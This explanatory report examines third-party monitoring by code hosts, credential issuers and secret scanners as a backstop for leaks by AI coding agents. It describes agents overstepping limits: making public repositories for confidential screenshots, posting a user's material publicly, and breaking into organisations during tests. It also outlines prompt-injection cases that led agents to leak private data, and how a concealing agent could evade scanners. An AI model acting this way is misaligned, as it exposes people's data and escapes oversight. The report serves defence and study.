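# Third-party monitoring as a backstop for errors made by deployed AI agents

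## What a backstop outside the developer means

Third-party monitoring of AI agents is detection by someone other than the company that built the agent (its developer) or the person or organisation that put it to work (its deployer). It can serve as a backstop, a safeguard meant to limit harm after earlier ones have failed. Suppose a coding agent publishes a company's password by mistake. The website that hosts the code may spot the password, and the service that issued it may cancel it before a thief uses it. Neither built the agent or gave it a task, and often neither knows that an agent was involved.

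### What agents do, and what they hold

A deployed agent is an AI system in real use that takes actions with tools, with little step-by-step human approval. The agents that matter most here write software. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a coding agent that routinely reads a repository (a software project's files and their history), runs tests, pushes its changes to a shared server, opens a pull request (a proposed change that waits for review), publishes packages for other programmers to install, and sets up machines in the cloud. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on the code-hosting platform GitHub and found signs of an agent on 17.8% of them as of 1 December, a figure that excludes agents that leave no sign.

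Most of these actions require access to some service, which the agent gets by presenting a credential, a string such as an API key, token or password that gives access to whoever holds it. Ganesan explains that agents usually inherit the credentials already on the developer's machine, such as a GitHub access token, a login profile for a cloud provider, or a token for publishing to npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. The service checks the string but cannot identify the sender, so anyone with a copy can use it from any computer to do anything the credential permits.

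People leaked credentials long before agents did. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, up 34% in a year. GitGuardian has the data, but it also sells secret detection, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

The harm rarely falls only on whoever made the mistake. A developer's key often opens a database full of other people's records, and GitHub (2018) listed accessing customer data as a typical use of a stolen token, along with mining cryptocurrency at someone else's expense. Private material can also leak with no credential involved. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes apps built with AI coding tools that exposed conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, summaries of doctors' conversations with patients at a hospital,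 and recordings of school lessons. The patients and pupils had no part in building the apps and no practical way to check them.

### One error, followed through the layers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before it runs a command on a developer's machine. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the agent saves a rule in a settings file inside the project folder, and the rule is often the exact command, including any password in it, according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). Researchers at the security firm Apiiro found this file in more than 100,000 public repositories, about 1,100 of which contained secrets.

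Several safeguards stand between the saved password and a thief.

The first safeguard is the agent's own check. An agent could decline to store a password in plain text, or keep the file containing it out of anything it uploads. Claude Code attempts the second. According to Anthropic's documentation, it adds an entry to the developer's global ignore list, which tells the version-control program Git what to leave out. But the list is stored on one machine, so the protection may not apply if a colleague copies the repository to another computer.

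The deployer's review is the next check. A developer can look over the changed files before pushing them, or run a secret scanner, a program that searches files for strings that look like credentials. Sources disagree about how often anyone gets the chance. Apiiro reports that Claude Code often commits changes to the settings file by itself, while Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said the cases arose when people created the files and checked them in by hand. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help, against 1.5% of all public commits, but these figures don't settle the disagreement. GitGuardian warned against reading the gap as a simple tool failure, since developers still control what they accept and push. Two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the roughly 1,100 secrets, so scanning helps only partly.

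The first third party in the sequence is the host, the platform where the material appears. GitHub's *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot* describes its push protection as blocking commits that contain sensitive data, but it blocks only what it recognises. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 500,000 working credentials in public repositories, about 200,000 of which appeared after GitHub had made push protection the default.

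If the upload goes through, the host can still scan what is now public and alert someone who can disable the password. GitHub scans public repositories automatically, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning*. The scan can't make the password private again, because someone may already have copied the project, and deleting the file from the original leaves it in the copy.

That somebody is usually the issuer, the service that created the credential and can revoke it. For instance, when GitHub finds an exposed Anthropic token in a public repository, it forwards the token to Anthropic, which revokes it and notifies the user (GitHub, 2024). Apiiro's findings also included database passwords and root logins, which give full control of a server. A company typically sets those itself, so no outside issuer can revoke them.

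Finally, whoever runs the system that the credential opens may notice a strange login, but it would be unwise to count on this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests that wrongly had live internet access. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. These were active break-ins during tests, so they are only loose evidence about ordinary leaks, but a login with a stolen, valid password should, if anything, be harder to notice than a break-in.

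| Layer | Who runs it | Third party? | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own check | Agent developer | No | Prevention |
| Review before upload | Deployer | No | Prevention |
| Block on upload | Host | Yes | Prevention |
| Scan after publication | Host | Yes | Detection |
| Revocation | Issuer | Usually | Response |
| Victim's own detection | Owner of the exposed system | Yes, unless the owner is the deployer | Detection |

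Sometimes the issuer is also the agent's developer. If Claude Code leaks an Anthropic token, for example, only the host's part of the work is done outside the developer. The table has no row for independent security researchers, who do the same job as the host's scan but with fewer powers.

### Prevention, detection and response

Security engineers call an arrangement like this defense in depth. It layers several safeguards so that a single failure does not by itself lead to harm. Prevention keeps private material from becoming public, detection finds material that has become public anyway, and response limits the damage, for example by revoking a key, taking down a file or warning the people affected. Detection protects people only if a response follows, so the number of leaks a vendor finds does not measure how much harm it prevents.

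Some defences don't fit neatly under any of these headings. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the security of AI-written software, includes restricting what an agent can reach and using credentials that expire quickly. These measures are in place before any leak and make a leaked credential less useful.

Additional layers of monitoring add less protection if they all fail on the same cases. For example, a scanner on the developer's laptop and a scanner at the host may search for the same text patterns, in which case both will miss the same secrets.

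### Mistakes, manipulation and goals of the agent's own

In September 2026 researchers at Glow Labs, a security group, began notifying companies of a leak they called PixelLeak. Developers had asked coding agents to show that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepted images in pull requests only through a browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some posted the screenshots in public repositories instead. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports more than 13,000 images from developers at over 300 organisations. Images from a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees showed a utility company's billing records. When Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a toy project, the agent explained its step openly: "so I created a new public repo".

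The agent made an honest mistake. It was doing its assigned task, but in a way its deployer would have forbidden if asked.

An agent can also do harm because an outsider has manipulated it, usually through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read as part of its work. Ganesan recounts a 2025 case in which someone filed a malicious issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. An agent that read it then copied material from private repositories into a public pull request. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, found that such attacks were rare. Of the 43 it identified, 19 tried to steal the agent's secrets.

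An agent might also leak material in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it, but there is little evidence of this. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own in the break-ins described above. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, describes a less clear case in which an early version of that model posted an internal user's code-related material as a public gist (a small shared file on GitHub) "against the user's intent". Anthropic classified this as reckless leaking, which is closer to carelessness than to a plan.

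A scanner searches a public file for a token in the same way whatever led the agent to put it there, but the cause affects the chance of finding it. Outside monitoring has its best chance with honest mistakes, because the agent makes no effort to hide them. An attacker who planted the instructions is waiting for the output and can use it immediately, and an agent with something to conceal could encode the material or send it through a channel that nobody scans. A good record at catching honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how well monitoring handles attacks or deliberate concealment.

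### Where the practice came from

Starting was unusually easy for GitHub because it both hosted public code and issued credentials, so it needed nobody else's cooperation. The credentials were OAuth access tokens, which let an application act on a user's account. In 2015 GitHub announced that it would revoke any of these tokens pushed to a public repository and email the user who had pushed it.

GitHub's early scanner used fast, hand-tuned code patched into Git itself, but it looked only for strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, the format of GitHub's own tokens. The same files also contained users' keys for cloud and payment companies, so GitHub built a scanner that could search for many formats at once. It tested the new scanner privately with several providers from April 2018 and opened it as a public beta that October. According to CyberScoop, the beta covered credentials issued by Amazon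 Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Slack, Stripe and GitHub itself.

Once other issuers joined, GitHub sent each candidate credential to its issuer, with the name of the repository and the commit that introduced it. The issuer checked whether the credential was real, decided whether to revoke it, and typically told the owner what had happened. In its 2018 account, GitHub mentions a delighted user who got such a notice less than a minute after pushing a highly sensitive credential. This is a single case chosen by the company, but it shows what the arrangement could do at its best.

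The split also made results hard to judge. Hutchings (2019), then a product manager at GitHub, announced that the company had sent its partners one billion tokens by August 2019. According to a footnote in the announcement, that count may include false positives, and partners did not report back how many tokens were valid. The count therefore doesn't show how much harm sending the tokens prevented.

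### Four questions for judging a backstop

A backstop outside the developer can prevent harm only if an outsider can see the error and recognises it as one, and someone then acts in time.

Whether anyone notices a leak depends on where the material ends up and who is looking. In 93% of the PixelLeak cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, outside the company accounts that security teams watch. Glow Labs could find them because they were public. A repository scanner can't find a secret that an agent prints to output nobody keeps.

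A monitoring program can read a public file and still fail to recognize that it contains sensitive information. In *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, Heaton (2026) explains that this applies to PixelLeak because the scanners that would flag a password in a code file read only text, so they miss a picture of an internal admin page.

A third party's report of an error only helps if someone acts on it. On 2 March 2025 GitGuardian alerted an employee of the AI company xAI to an API key that the employee had exposed on GitHub. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly, the journalist Brian Krebs (2025) reported. The team told GitGuardian to file the report through its bug bounty programme. By GitGuardian's own account, the repository was removed and the key revoked within hours, but nobody notified GitGuardian. A person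 leaked this key, but a report of an agent's leak would have gone through the same channels. The delay does not look exceptional. When GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Acting in time means closing the exposure window, which runs from the moment a credential becomes public until it stops working. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2025-07-23* (2025) records one such window, in an incident that involved no AI agent. At 15:35 someone pushed a file that contained a GitHub token and other credentials in compressed form. An engineer noticed at 16:08. The team then had to identify the token's owner and failed twice to revoke it, and GitHub still accepted the token after a third attempt. The token stopped working at 18:04, about two and a half hours after the push, and only 33 minutes of that time had passed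 before the engineer noticed the leak.

Two and a half hours was soon enough only if no stranger had found the error by then. One of Anthropic's test incidents shows more clearly how much harm can happen during a delay. A model had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and the registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including a security company's malware scanner. The model took credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

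## Which agent errors an outsider can notice

Anyone planning to rely on third-party monitoring should first work out which of the agent's errors would leave a record outside the deployer's systems, and who would have access to that record.

### Listing an agent's possible errors

A list of errors an outsider can notice should start from what the agent can reach, because its access limits the errors it can make. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* provides a scale of six autonomy levels, from L0 to L5. At L2, the agent only proposes edits, and a person accepts or rejects each set of changes. At L3, it runs commands, so a mistake can affect the developer's machine, the server that builds the software and any connected service. At L4, it works without step-by-step approval and can reach production, the live systems that customers use. One team may run an agent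 at L2 while another runs the same product at L4, so each deployment needs its own list.

The survey also marks five boundaries that data and authority cross, and going through them one by one helps to find errors that are easy to overlook:

- **Human and agent:** a developer pastes a working key into the chat.
- **Agent and model:** the agent opens a file of passwords and sends the contents to the company that runs the model.
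- **Agent and tools:** the agent runs a deletion command on the wrong database.
- **Local machine and cloud:** the agent starts expensive machines that nobody asked for.
- **Agent and the wider software ecosystem:** the agent publishes a package with private files inside.

For each error, the next step is to ask who keeps a record of the action and who can read that record.

### Three degrees of visibility

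Agent errors fall into three groups, depending on who can see the traces they leave. *Publicly visible* errors leave a trace anyone can read, such as a commit, a package or a comment. Errors *visible to the service* leave a trace only in the records of the system the agent acted on, such as a cloud provider's logs. Errors *invisible from outside* leave nothing a third party could read.

| Error | Group | Who can see it | Time available to limit harm |
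|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a password to a public repository | Publicly visible | Anyone | Until a stranger uses it, possibly minutes |
| Posting a screenshot of customer records in a public repository | Publicly visible | Anyone who finds the repository | Until a stranger copies it |
| Pushing a password to a private repository | Visible to the service | The host, and people with access | Until someone with access misuses it or the repository becomes public |
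| Starting cloud machines that nobody asked for | Visible to the service | The cloud provider and its customer | None before costs begin, which then grow by the hour |
| Deleting the wrong records in a private database | Invisible from outside | The deployer | Until the last good backup expires |
| Reading a password into the model's context (the text it works from) | Invisible from outside | The deployer, and the agent's developer if it keeps the session | Until someone extracts the password |
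| Printing a customer's details on a screen that nothing records | Invisible from outside | Whoever is watching | Seconds |

A service that can see an action often can't tell that it is a mistake. GitGuardian describes a flaw in Amazon's coding assistant that Wiz Research disclosed in June 2026. A hostile settings file in a project could start a program that inherited the developer's live credentials for Amazon's cloud. In Wiz's demonstration, the program sent Amazon a request to identify the account the credentials belonged to. Amazon would have received a routine request with valid credentials, and an agent's mistake made with a valid login would look just as ordinary.

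Errors that outsiders can't see sometimes come to light, usually because someone was watching from the inside. Sonar's *your secrets are leaking to ai coding agents* describes how a security researcher caught Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, uploading developers' entire repositories to a cloud storage bucket. The traffic included a fake key and a fake database password, both unredacted. Neither a code host nor the issuer of a real key could have seen that upload.

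An error that outsiders cannot notice at first can also become noticeable later. Some of the secrets that Apiiro found on GitHub were in saved conversations with agents. No outsider could have known about a password in one of these conversations while the conversation stayed on the developer's machine. The password became publicly visible when the conversation went into a public repository.

Most available measurements cover publicly visible errors, because researchers can collect those without permission. These measurements can't show whether such errors are more common or more harmful than other errors.

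### Secrets in commits made with Claude Code

GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits assisted by Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. To make this comparison, it had to know which commits the agent had worked on. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* describes the assisted commits as "co-authored by Claude Code". Claude Code normally adds a line to the commit message naming itself as co-author, and GitGuardian presumably searched for that line.

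The label Claude Code adds to its commits is easy to search for, but it can mislead. If a developer switches it off, the agent's work looks like a person's. A developer can also type a password into a file by hand and let Claude Code commit it, which makes the mistake look like the agent's.

The comparison group, "all public commits", also includes commits made with Claude Code and other agents. If agents made a tenth of all public commits and leaked secrets in 3.2% of them, the rate for the remaining commits would be (1.5 − 0.1 × 3.2) / 0.9, or about 1.3%. Including the agent commits would then make the gap look slightly smaller than it is.

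Differences in the work could explain much more of the higher rate. Help Net Security attributes it to speed, because developers connect services, test them and commit a working prototype before anyone has decided where to keep the credentials. A new project that connects to many services needs many keys, whether a person or an agent writes it. Agents may also make larger commits, with more lines where a secret could appear, and a rate per commit doesn't adjust for that.

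The design can't separate the agent's effect from that of the people and projects that use it, so the results call for a broader caution than GitGuardian's own warning against blaming the tool. A fairer test would compare the same developers on similar work with and without the agent. The raw figure is still useful for planning a backstop, because about one in 31 of these commits contained a secret, whatever the reason.

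GitGuardian also found 24,008 unique secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Many of these mistakes were probably made by people rather than agents, because quickstart guides tell developers to paste credentials into the files.

### Passwords saved with command approvals

Apiiro had a better starting point, because Claude Code itself writes the settings file that holds the saved approvals.

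Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of this file and found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of them, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). It found another 1,160 secrets elsewhere, for a total of 2,539 across 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) lists the other places as the projects' histories, a settings file that teams share, and saved agent conversations. (InfoQ gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the first file, but the total adds up only if that is the number of files.) A monitor that checked only the current version of the obvious file would have missed 46% of the secrets.

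*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Apiiro found a real secret in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The file grows each time a developer permanently approves another command. A host with limited capacity could therefore reasonably check the largest files first.

The evidence that the agent wrote these secrets into the file is strong. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which suggests that the cause is how the program stores approvals rather than any one model's judgement. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved the full command by default, so the numbers provide little evidence about agents in general.

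Apiiro and Anthropic disagree about who published the file. Anthropic says people check it in themselves, and one first-hand account fits this. A security specialist writing for ironPeak describes personally committing the file, with database passwords and API keys inside, and noticing only afterwards. This single case doesn't show how often the agent makes the commit.

Apiiro did not test the credentials, as IT Post notes, so an unknown share may already have been invalid. About 1.1% of the published settings files contained a secret, but the study left out users who kept their files private, so that figure is not the chance that a given Claude Code user will leak one.

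TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports a scan of roughly 46,500 npm packages, 428 of which also included the same file. Live credentials appeared in 33 of those files, or about one in 13, compared with one in 93 of the copies that Apiiro examined. I wouldn't read much into that difference, since the two scans covered different material and may have used different tests for what counts as a secret.

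 The scan does show that a monitor reading only repositories would miss one of the routes by which this file becomes public.

According to IT Post, Anthropic's head of Claude Code said on the forum Hacker News that the team was considering a feature to strip secrets from saved approvals. Such a feature would not by itself remove secrets from the copies that are already public.

### Screenshots posted for reviewers

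Glow's *PixelLeak* traces its 13,000 images to more than 900 repositories. Corvin (2026) gives the exact number of organisations in the headline, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*.

Glow's laboratory test shows how an agent comes to make this error. The agent had to let reviewers see the screenshots and leave only the changed file in the private repository. GitHub fetches the images in a pull request anonymously, so it can't display privately stored ones. The agent met both requirements by creating a public repository. Nobody had told it that the screenshots were confidential.

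The images were public but hard to notice. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers ran gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code review under its own tag. Anyone who knows the tag can download them. Glow warns that images attached to a release (a packaged version of a project) don't appear in the repository's list of files, so the project can look empty to a visitor.

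In early July, agents working for several engineers at one software vendor began using the workaround of posting screenshots publicly. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of reusable instructions, to apply to every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. Glow began notifying affected organisations on 9 September, about two months after the first uploads.

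The evidence of agent authorship is weaker here than in Apiiro's study. Glow states that each case it investigated began with a developer's request to an agent. The laboratory test supports this, since one agent will create a public repository without being asked, but it can't show who posted any particular image. The gitshot tag only identifies a tool, which a person can also run.

The total counts images, and a single vendor supplied more than a thousand of them. Nobody can turn it into an error rate without knowing how many times agents handled screenshots safely. It probably understates the number of exposed images, since Glow expects that other organisations are affected.

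### Credentials leaked by agent skills

Developers also share skills like the one at the software vendor through public online marketplaces. A typical skill combines plain-language instructions with code. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace, SkillsMP.

Keyword searches and an analysis of the code and instructions narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidate skills. The researchers ran each one with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, three times under normal conditions and three times with hostile text planted in the material that the skill read. A skill went forward if it showed signs of a leak in at least two normal runs or at least one hostile run. Three reviewers then examined the remaining 1,427 skills and judged 907 harmless, 437 careless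 and 83 malicious. The careless and malicious skills, which leaked credentials, made up 3.1% of the original sample.

Only some of the careless skills contain errors that are visible from outside. In 107 of them, the developer had written a credential into the published files, where anyone could read it. A larger number, 352, exposed sensitive values while running, mostly through messages that developers had added for testing and forgotten to remove. Agent software feeds such messages into the model's context, so someone able to question the agent could ask it for those values.

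A leak of this second type happens in the user's own session and leaves no public trace. But the faulty line of code is public, so an outsider can find it before it exposes anyone's credentials. Third parties who look for causes can therefore catch some errors whose effects they could never see.

An ordinary secret scanner is not enough to find these problems, however. In 76.3% of the affected skills, Chen and colleagues could identify the problem only by reading the instructions and the code together. The code alone was enough in 20.6%.

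To see whether AI had helped write the skills with published credentials, the team searched the skills' commit messages for references to assistants such as Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT. They found references for 72% of the skills and suggest that coding assistants may be spreading insecure habits. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a reference shows only that an assistant helped somewhere in the project, and the developer may have added the key. The 72% should also be compared with the rate among skills that leaked nothing, because people who write skills for agents probably use agents for much of their code.

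The 3.1% figure is more likely too low than too high for SkillsMP. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it could not follow a secret after the program copied it into another variable. The test runs may also have missed some faults. Other marketplaces could have quite different rates.

### Leaks that no issuer can revoke

Once an issuer cancels a stolen key, every copy stops working, including copies that nobody knows about. Leaked credentials are therefore easier to contain than most leaked information, but many keep working for years because nobody cancels them.

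An issuer can't disable a leaked screenshot as it can a leaked credential. Glow found images from a financial services firm that showed the internal treasury console and a dollar withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. Two recordings showed the process of moving money. A fraudster could learn a lot from these without any password. Glow advises companies to remove exposed images everywhere, ask anyone with a copy to do the same, and replace any credentials legible in them, which is the only step an issuer can help with.

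Plain text causes the same difficulty. Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* reports a case on ClawdINT, an open platform where agents post assessments of current events. In a July 2026 test that GitGuardian recounts, the security group Noma Labs manipulated an agent on GitHub into copying a private project's introductory file into a public comment. If leaked text like this contains no credential, a secret scanner won't detect it, and there is nothing for an issuer to cancel.

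Instructions can keep causing harm because agents follow them repeatedly. Deleting the software vendor's thousand screenshots would not have stopped the leak while its agents still had the skill with instructions to post more. Someone at the company had to find and remove the skill.

Public skills are even harder to withdraw. SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills after Chen and colleagues reported them, but a marketplace controls only its own listings. One malicious program had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. Published credentials also remained in more than 50 independent copies after developers deleted them from the original projects. Issuers could still revoke those credentials, making every copy useless, but nobody could do the same for the malicious instructions.

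A list of an agent's possible errors should record what would stop the harm from each one and who could do it. A single request to the issuer may be enough for a leaked key, but a leaked screenshot may require the host to take it down and someone to warn the customers shown in it. Even then, there may be no way to know who kept a copy.

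## Finding leaked credentials by scanning public code

An issuer can cancel a leaked key only after someone finds it. Secret scanners do much of this searching on public code hosts. The task is difficult because source code is full of long, random-looking strings that don't give access to anything, such as file fingerprints, build numbers and sample values copied from a manual.

### How a scanner recognises a credential

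A credential is easiest to recognise when its issuer gives it a fixed format. Amazon's cloud keys, an example used by the security firm Praetorian, start with one of eight four-letter prefixes, such as AKIA, followed by exactly 16 capital letters or digits. A scanner can check every file for this format using a regular expression (a compact description of a text pattern). Accidental matches are rare, because only about one in 210,000 random strings of 20 capitals and digits would begin with one of the eight prefixes.

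A matching string may still not be a key. Praetorian's sample, AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, fits the pattern perfectly and is a placeholder.

Some issuers reduce false matches by including a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the string. In 2021 GitHub began issuing tokens with a prefix such as "ghp_" and a six-character checksum at the end. A scanner can repeat the calculation without contacting anyone, and a string that somebody made up for a manual will almost certainly fail. A string that passes has the right form but may no longer work as a token.

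GitHub's older 40-character tokens had neither a prefix nor a checksum and looked exactly like Git commit identifiers. A prefix also identifies the issuer, so whoever finds a leaked key knows where to report it. Thieves can search for the same prefix, so it is better to check code for it before publication than after.

Many credentials have no fixed form. One way to look for them is to measure how random a string is, on the theory that people write words and computers generate keys. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

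H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum runs over all the different characters in the string. The result, in bits per character, is higher when a string uses many different characters about equally often. In "password", s fills two of the eight places and six other letters fill one each, so H = (2/8) × 2 + 6 × (1/8) × 3 = 2.75. The maximum for an eight-character string is 3, reached when all eight characters are different. Entropy therefore barely distinguishes "password" from a good random password of the same length.

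The measure is more informative for longer strings, but harmless ones can still score high. The placeholder Amazon key above scores 3.68, and a typical commit identifier about 3.7. The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so the word EXAMPLE at the end of the placeholder doesn't lower its score. *Secret Breach Prevention in Software Issue Reports* (2024) lists commit identifiers, web addresses, file paths and dummy passwords among the sources of noise when scanning bug reports.

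The text around a string often shows whether it is a real secret. A 40-character string is probably harmless after the word "commit" but probably not after "api_key =". *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses this context. It first applies 761 regular expressions to a draft bug report, then passes each match, with 200 characters of surrounding text, to a small language model trained to separate real secrets from placeholders. On the team's test data, 6.8% of the matches were real secrets. Of the matches the model kept, 92.5% were real, but that share fell to about half on a sample of 178 real projects.

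The final test is a validity check, in which GitHub sends the credential to a harmless address on the issuer's service, typically one that returns details of the account it belongs to. If the issuer accepts the request, the credential still works. GitHub began in 2023 with the most common types of credential, which covered roughly 80% of new alerts. It had reached 32 types by 2025, when it used a coding agent to add almost 90 more within a few weeks. Engineers still picked the address for each issuer, because the agent could not reliably find the least intrusive one and a poor choice could read or change something in a stranger's account.

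GitHub offers no validity check for plain passwords, private keys or database connection strings (lines that combine a database's address with its login). A plain password doesn't show which system it opens, and testing a connection string would mean logging in to a stranger's database.

### Choosing where to scan

The same detector protects more or less depending on when it runs.

| Where the scan runs | Who can run it | What it can still prevent | Main cost |
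|---|---|---|---|
| Before commit | The deployer, or the agent | The leak, including copies in the project's history | Setting it up on every machine, where people or agents can skip it |
| At upload | The host | Publication | A false alarm stops someone's work |
| After publication | The host, or anyone if the code is public | Misuse, if someone revokes the credential first | A race against thieves |
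| Across history | The host, the owner, or anyone if the code is public | Misuse of old credentials that still work | A large backlog of alerts |
| Issues and comments | The host, or a tool on the writer's computer | Misuse, or the leak itself if the tool runs before posting | More false alarms, because the text is messy |
| Container images and package files | The builder, the registry, or anyone if they are public | Publication if it runs before release, otherwise misuse | Unpacking and searching large files |

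Scanning before a commit can keep a password out of a project's Git history. Git keeps every saved version of a file, so if a developer commits a password and deletes it in the next commit, anyone who copies the project still gets it. Gitleaks and TruffleHog can both run before a commit, but nobody outside the deployer can make sure that they do.

Only the host can put a check in front of every upload. GitHub's *What is push protection?* lists the routes that push protection covers: pushes from the command line, edits and file uploads in the browser, requests to GitHub's API, and actions by agents through one connection described below. A mistaken block interrupts someone's work, so the host has to be fairly sure that an upload contains a credential before refusing it. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* describes the resulting compromise, in which push protection blocks definite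 credentials and the later scan picks up less certain ones.

After publication, GitHub scans the full history on every branch of a repository, and periodically scans again when it adds new credential types. A token missed last year can therefore raise an alert today. GitHub scanned its own code the same way, found more than 20,000 secrets in over 15,000 repositories, and took nine months to clear the alerts. A company scanning its history for the first time should plan time for clearing alerts.

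Secrets also leak through issues and comments, because people paste error messages and settings into them without treating them as code. Rahman and colleagues asked 50 people to file ten bug reports each and watch for secrets. When working without a detection tool, 66% still submitted secrets they had overlooked. The volunteers included acquaintances of the research team and the reports were set exercises, so the exact percentage means little, but the result suggests that careful reading is a poor safeguard. GitHub scans issues, pull requests, discussions and wikis, but it does so after the text is posted.

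Build logs, the records a server keeps while it tests and packages software, have had less protection. An agent that prints a token while debugging can leave it in the log. GitHub (2026) began scanning these logs on 9 November, as a preview for large paying customers. An administrator has to switch the scanning on, and it covers only logs created after that and detects only credentials in a known issuer's format. It sends no notifications, so someone has to remember to check the list of alerts.

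Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, can hold credentials that appear in no repository. Images are built in layers, and a file deleted in one layer remains in the layer beneath. Help Net Security's *Using AI to reduce false positives in secrets scanners* points out that images and build logs are often public on purpose, which makes a secret inside them more dangerous. The person building the image or package can scan the finished file before release. Scanning only the source code would miss anything the build process added.

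### What GitHub blocks and what it only reports

GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for credentials from particular providers, and push protection covers most of them. Push protection checks only for recent versions of each token, because patterns for older formats are more likely to match harmless text. A token in an older format can still work, so if an agent copies one from a neglected settings file, push protection may miss it, leaving the later scan to find it.

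Support varies by issuer even within the list. GitHub applies all of its measures to an Anthropic API key: it blocks the upload, alerts the repository's owner, checks whether the key is valid, and reports it to Anthropic. For a service token from the password manager 1Password, GitHub blocks the upload and alerts the owner, but has no arrangement to report the token to 1Password. Anyone setting up a backstop can look up which of these steps apply to each credential their agent holds.

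Private keys and database connection strings form a separate, generic group. GitHub can recognise many of them reliably, since a private key usually has a standard header line, but they have no issuer for GitHub to notify.

Most of the basic system, including the automatic scan, is free for public repositories. GitHub made push protection free for them in May 2023, as it announced in *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public repositories* (2023), and has since turned it on by default for individual accounts. Private repositories need a paid security plan. A paying organisation can also add patterns for its own internal credentials and turn on blocking for provider patterns that GitHub doesn't block by default.

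Push protection comes in two versions, and the difference matters for anyone supervising an agent. The default version belongs to the user's account and covers that user's pushes to any public repository. If the user overrides it, GitHub raises no alert. The second version belongs to the repository, and an administrator has to enable it under a paid plan. Overriding it creates an alert, adds an entry to the audit log, and sends an email to the owners and administrators who are watching the repository.

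Under the repository version, anyone with write access can override a block by choosing one of three reasons. "I'll fix it later" leaves an open alert. "It's used in tests" and "It's a false positive" each create an alert that GitHub immediately closes. An agent working with a developer's login has that developer's write access, so it may be able to give a reason and continue. An agent that has mistaken a live key for test data would choose "It's used in tests" in good faith, and catching the mistake would then depend on someone reading closed alerts.

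GitHub's remedy for this is delegated bypass, which lets only chosen people override a block and makes everyone else ask them. In the same settings, an administrator can exempt a trusted account from push protection altogether. An administrator might do this for an agent's account because its pushes keep failing, but that would remove the check from the account that most needs it.

Push protection covers employees' own projects only if they leave the account setting on. GitHub also sells public monitoring, which alerts a company when its members leak secrets in public repositories anywhere on the platform. This would cover the personal accounts where most of the PixelLeak images appeared, but only for credentials in a form the scanner can read.

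### Passwords with no fixed form

Passwords that people make up have no prefix, checksum or standard length. According to GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI*, regular expressions produced too many false alarms on such passwords to be much use, so the company turned to language models that read the surrounding code. GitHub's *Secret scanning detects generic passwords with AI (public beta)* (2024) announced a version that could raise alerts only after a push. GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024) reports that when the feature came out of testing that October, it still ignored image files and stopped at 100 passwords per push.

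In October 2026 GitHub replaced the large language model behind this feature with a much smaller one trained only for this task. *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. Regular expressions first pick out strings that might be credentials. The model then scores how likely each one is to be real, based on the string itself, the file's location, the names of nearby variables and the surrounding text. Strings that score above a threshold trigger an alert or a block.

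GitHub trained the model on real secrets and false alarms that people had labelled, plus artificial examples of hard cases such as test data and public keys. It also kept near-identical examples from appearing in both the training and evaluation sets, because that overlap would have made the model look better than it was.

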